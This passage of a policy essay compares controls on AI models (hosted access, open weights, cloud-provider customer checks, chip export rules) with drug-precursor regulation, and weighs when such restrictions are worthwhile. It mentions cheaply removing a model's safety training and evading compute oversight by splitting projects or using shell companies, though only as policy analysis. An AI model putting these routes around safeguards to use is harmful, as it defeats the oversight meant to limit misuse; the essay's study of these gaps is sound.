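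The controls also worked only when users had no close substitute. The permanganate rule had its longest apparent effect after it covered the chemical that producers had switched to, while Afghan bomb-makers moved from fertiliser to potassium chlorate. A hosted model meets this condition only while it is clearly ahead of the models people can download. In October 2026, that lead was about six to seven months for hacking. Withholding an open-weight model when similar ones are already available achieves very little.

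Upstream controls work better when suppliers can tell lawful users from other users. Few cooks shop at vape shops, so a ban on sales there affects few of them, whereas a fertiliser seller could not have distinguished Breivik from other farmers. Developers that host their models can make this distinction for a few hundred vetted organisations, but struggle to do so for millions of anonymous accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot treat users differently at all.

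Lists of restricted items have to change as quickly as people find ways around them. The EU had some success with two ecstasy precursors that it scheduled within about two years, and much less when scheduling took seven. A developer that hosts its model can respond much faster because it can change a filter for every customer at once, but a developer that releases the model's weights cannot update copies that other people hold. Government rules for either kind of model may be as slow to change as chemical schedules.

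The last condition is cooperation from the country where the supply originates. Officials in two countries stopped three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor by acting on the same PEN Online notice. The Czech Republic had less help when it restricted cold medicines, because they remained easy to buy in neighbouring countries. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became more involved there afterwards, with no clear improvement in arrests or non-fatal poisonings.

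The effect of cooperation on fentanyl is less certain. Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) suggests that diplomatic pressure did more than decades of street-level arrests. But Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions another explanation for the drop, that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

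International cooperation on AI is weak where it matters most, between the United States and China. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American hosted models, and some of those developers publish their own weights. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts that a few weeks after the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then its full weights. Because people can download weights from another country at almost no cost, one country that permits a release can supply all the others.

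These conditions come from a small number of cases, and nobody has tested them as a set. Even the 1995 closures, which met several of them, had an effect for only about 18 months. Hosted models meet most of the conditions for a limited time if the developer keeps the number of customers small, but open-weight models meet almost none after release.

### Consumption and copying

Drug producers use up their precursors and have to buy more. If a diverter takes 1% of each of 100 equal shipments, illegal producers can make only as much as that 1% of the supply allows. Better checks that halve the diversion also halve what illegal producers can make.

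Model weights behave differently, because a thief can copy them without limit. Suppose that 100 organisations hold the weights of a model and that each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and one leak is enough to supply everyone. Halving each organisation's chance to 0.5% reduces the overall chance only to about 39%. To get it below 10%, each organisation would need a chance of about 0.1%, or the developer would have to share the weights with only ten organisations instead of 100. If the 1% is an annual risk, even ten holders have a 39% chance of at least one leak within five years.

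The calculation assumes that leaks are independent. If all 100 organisations used the same security software, one flaw might expose them all at once. In the extreme case where they all leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak would be 1%. Real organisations are somewhere between this case and full independence, but the early leak of Meta's first Llama model shows that leaks do happen.

The comparison with chemicals is still useful even though model weights can be copied. A single failure to control precursors can also be enough, because a bomber may need them only once, although that failure supplies one attack rather than an unlimited number. Governments control drug ingredients partly because they cannot recall the instructions for making the drug, which also spread by copying. Weights are more like the instructions than the ingredients in this respect.

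Running a leaked model still requires computing power, which the user has to keep paying for. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a leak of one is less useful to a lone hobbyist than to a company or a criminal group with money. A leaked model also becomes outdated as better ones appear, though a dangerous ability remains dangerous even if a newer model has more of it.

### What a host can observe and withdraw

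In other respects a hosted model is easier to control than a chemical, because the developer can still monitor, alter or withdraw it after giving a customer access. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its customers had no stock left to use.

A developer can admit a customer provisionally and withdraw access later if that proves to be a mistake, whereas a chemical seller has to judge correctly before delivery. The developer can therefore tolerate some vetting errors, provided it keeps logs and someone examines them. This works less well when answering a single request can cause immediate harm, such as a request for a working attack on a hospital's computers.

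Withdrawal also cannot undo distillation, since closing a competitor's account does not affect a model it has already trained on the answers.

### Why customer checks by cloud providers miss small modifications

Most people who train large models rent computers from a cloud provider, so the provider is another possible control point. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the American government require cloud providers to verify customers who use very large amounts of computing power. A provider would identify the customer and its ultimate owners, ask what the computing was for, and report high-risk customers. It would not need to read customers' data, because it already tracks each customer's chip hours for billing.

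Egan and Heim suggest starting the checks at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which they estimate cost $50 million. This would limit the checks to a handful of projects. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. A customer could do that 250,000 times for the cost of one GPT-4-sized training run. Newer models may cost more to alter, but the gap is so large that the increase would hardly affect the comparison.

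Small computing jobs can also add abilities to a model. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have.

A threshold low enough to catch these jobs would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers. The provider would still struggle to tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless, because both use the same chips and some services deliberately prevent the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller dangerous models, which they leave to other safeguards.

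Developers of large projects could also evade the scheme. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits to avoid this. An AI developer might similarly divide a project among several cloud providers or hide behind shell companies. Providers could compare customer records to catch this, but competition law may limit what they can share. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duty for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

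*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would require cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to a summary published by NYU, the companies would also have to report when those customers train large AI models that might help with malicious hacking. The identity check could cover customers running small fine-tuning jobs, but it wouldn't show what they were training, and Americans would be exempt. The Department of Commerce had not finalized the proposal by March 2025.

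The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Egan and Heim had pointed out the loophole three years earlier, so the rule took about as long as some chemical schedules.

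According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a government measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to address the risk of diversion, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

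The rule could slow a Chinese developer that wants to train a large model and publish it, but it does almost nothing to stop someone from modifying that model afterwards, which can take only a few chips. The rule also formally removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the next administration had declined to enforce.

### When a restriction is worth having

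Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, set out when restricting an AI capability is justified. They describe how society can act before anyone has the means to do harm, while the harm is spreading, or after it has happened. They generally prefer the later stages, because by then more is known about what a person did and intended. They call capability restrictions "often a blunt tool" and consider them worthwhile when later measures are inadequate, the potential harm is great, and the restriction affects misuse much more than ordinary use.

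Chemical weapons easily meet the first two tests, since it is hard to protect a crowd from a nerve agent and punishing the attacker afterwards does not save the victims. Fraudulent emails are a weaker case for restricting a model. They can look like ordinary marketing, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse many honest requests. Email filters can also stop some fraudulent emails before anyone is deceived. Anderljung and Hazell also think controls on physical ingredients and chemical-synthesis companies probably matter more than controls on the AI that designs toxins.

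They combine the costs and benefits in what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which in simplified form is

(harm from misuse ÷ benefit from use) × (share of misuse stopped ÷ share of use lost)

A restriction is worthwhile if the ratio of the harm it prevents to the good it blocks is above 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a model does a tenth as much harm as its lawful use does good. A filter that stops 50% of the misuse and 1% of the lawful use has a ratio of 0.1 × 50 / 1, or 5. But if nine in ten of the blocked misusers get the same help from an open-weight model, the filter prevents only 5% of the misuse. The ratio falls to 0.5, which means the filter blocks twice as much good as the harm it prevents.

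Nobody has reliable figures to put into this formula, which is its main weakness as a guide to policy. People who misuse a model hide what they do, and those who switch to another model are hard to count. The answer also changes over time, so a restriction that passes in January may fail in July, after a rival publishes its model's weights. Anderljung and Hazell reply in part that reducing the number of people able to cause harm is still desirable, even if some get around the restriction. That is reasonable when each additional attacker could kill many people, but much less so for minor fraud.

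### Which companies to regulate

Ball and Ramakrishnan address the separate problem of how a law should decide whom it covers. They want the duties to fall on large AI developers as companies, instead of depending on the particular model or use. Their example of a threshold is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that models change too quickly for a law to define the dangerous ones. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released the small o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. It probably fell well below the training threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. American law often regulates banks as companies because their products change quickly and depend on how the whole firm operates, whereas it approves medicines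 one product at a time.

The drug-precursor cases offer some support for this view. European producers repeatedly evaded lists of individual chemicals by inventing new chemicals, but the American closures of 1995 removed two companies regardless of what they might have sold next. Regulating the company also covers risks from combining its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful model that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

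A company might split itself up to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that a split would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise a more serious objection to their own proposal, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less, and they admit that they have no very good solution. An American spending threshold would probably reach neither a start-up like Abliteration nor Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose model it modified. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Their proposal therefore suits the hosted frontier models that upstream control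 already fits best.

### Whether rules for one company make another careless

Regulating only one layer of the industry could also change how firms in the other layer behave. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model of two firms, one that makes a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular market. They find that a weak safety rule for the second firm alone can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

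A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. The model maker adds some safety first, and the application company then adds more. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns each firm $8 million, and adding *x* units costs a firm *x*² million dollars. Without regulation, each firm adds 4 units, because a fifth would cost it $9 million and earn it only $8 million. The product has 8 units of safety, and each firm makes a $48 million profit.

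Now suppose the government requires the finished product to have at least 7 units of safety and makes only the application company responsible. The model maker can add nothing, knowing that the application company must supply all 7, so safety falls from 8 units to 7. The model maker earns $56 million without spending anything. The application company earns just $7 million, which is still better than leaving the market.

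If the government instead requires 5 units from the model maker and 10 in the finished product, each firm adds 5 and makes $55 million. The product is safer and both firms earn more than they did without regulation, because each can rely on the other to add its 5 units. In the full version, the firms also bargain over how to divide the revenue.

The Fast Company Middle East article compares this to a food-safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. In Laufer and colleagues' numerical example, regulating only the model maker improved safety slightly, and regulating both firms improved it more. This supports giving the upstream developer some of the duties, but not all of them.

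The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product and on the two firms sharing the revenue. Those conditions may hold for an AI developer and a company that makes software for doctors, but they do not hold for Abliteration, whose customers want fewer safeguards, or for a hobbyist who downloads free weights and pays the original developer nothing. Laufer and colleagues offer no evidence from a real industry and acknowledge that their model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Their result is a good reason to ask how both firms will respond to a rule, but a poor basis for predicting the size of their response.

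### Whether delay alone justifies the cost

At best, most of these controls only delay misuse, so their value depends on what people do with the extra time. A few months helped Project Glasswing's partners repair software but would do little against a biological threat. For biology, a restriction therefore has to be justified mainly by the unskilled people it permanently stops.

The cost depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose vetting customers prevents $5 million of harm a month and costs honest users $1 million a month. If a freely available model makes the vetting useless after six months, the restriction will have produced a net benefit of $24 million. If it remains in force anyway, its cost will cancel that benefit after two more years. Americans with colds still have to show identification to buy pseudoephedrine, two decades after most methamphetamine production moved to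 Mexico.

AI developers have one advantage over drug regulators: they release new models often, so they can vet the first users of each model and give defenders a head start. But that head start may be getting shorter, judging by UK AISI's estimates for hacking.

The same uncertainty affects decisions about open weights, which a developer cannot take back once they are released. The MAIAM paper notes that a 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor the risks and act as models improved. Waiting for evidence avoids unnecessary restrictions, but if the evidence arrives after a dangerous model is released, a restriction can apply only to later models.

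Delay alone can therefore justify vetting the users of a new hosted model if defenders have specific work to do in that time and the vetting ends once equivalent models are freely available. It only weakly justifies permanent limits on everyone, especially if nobody has a plan for using the extra months.
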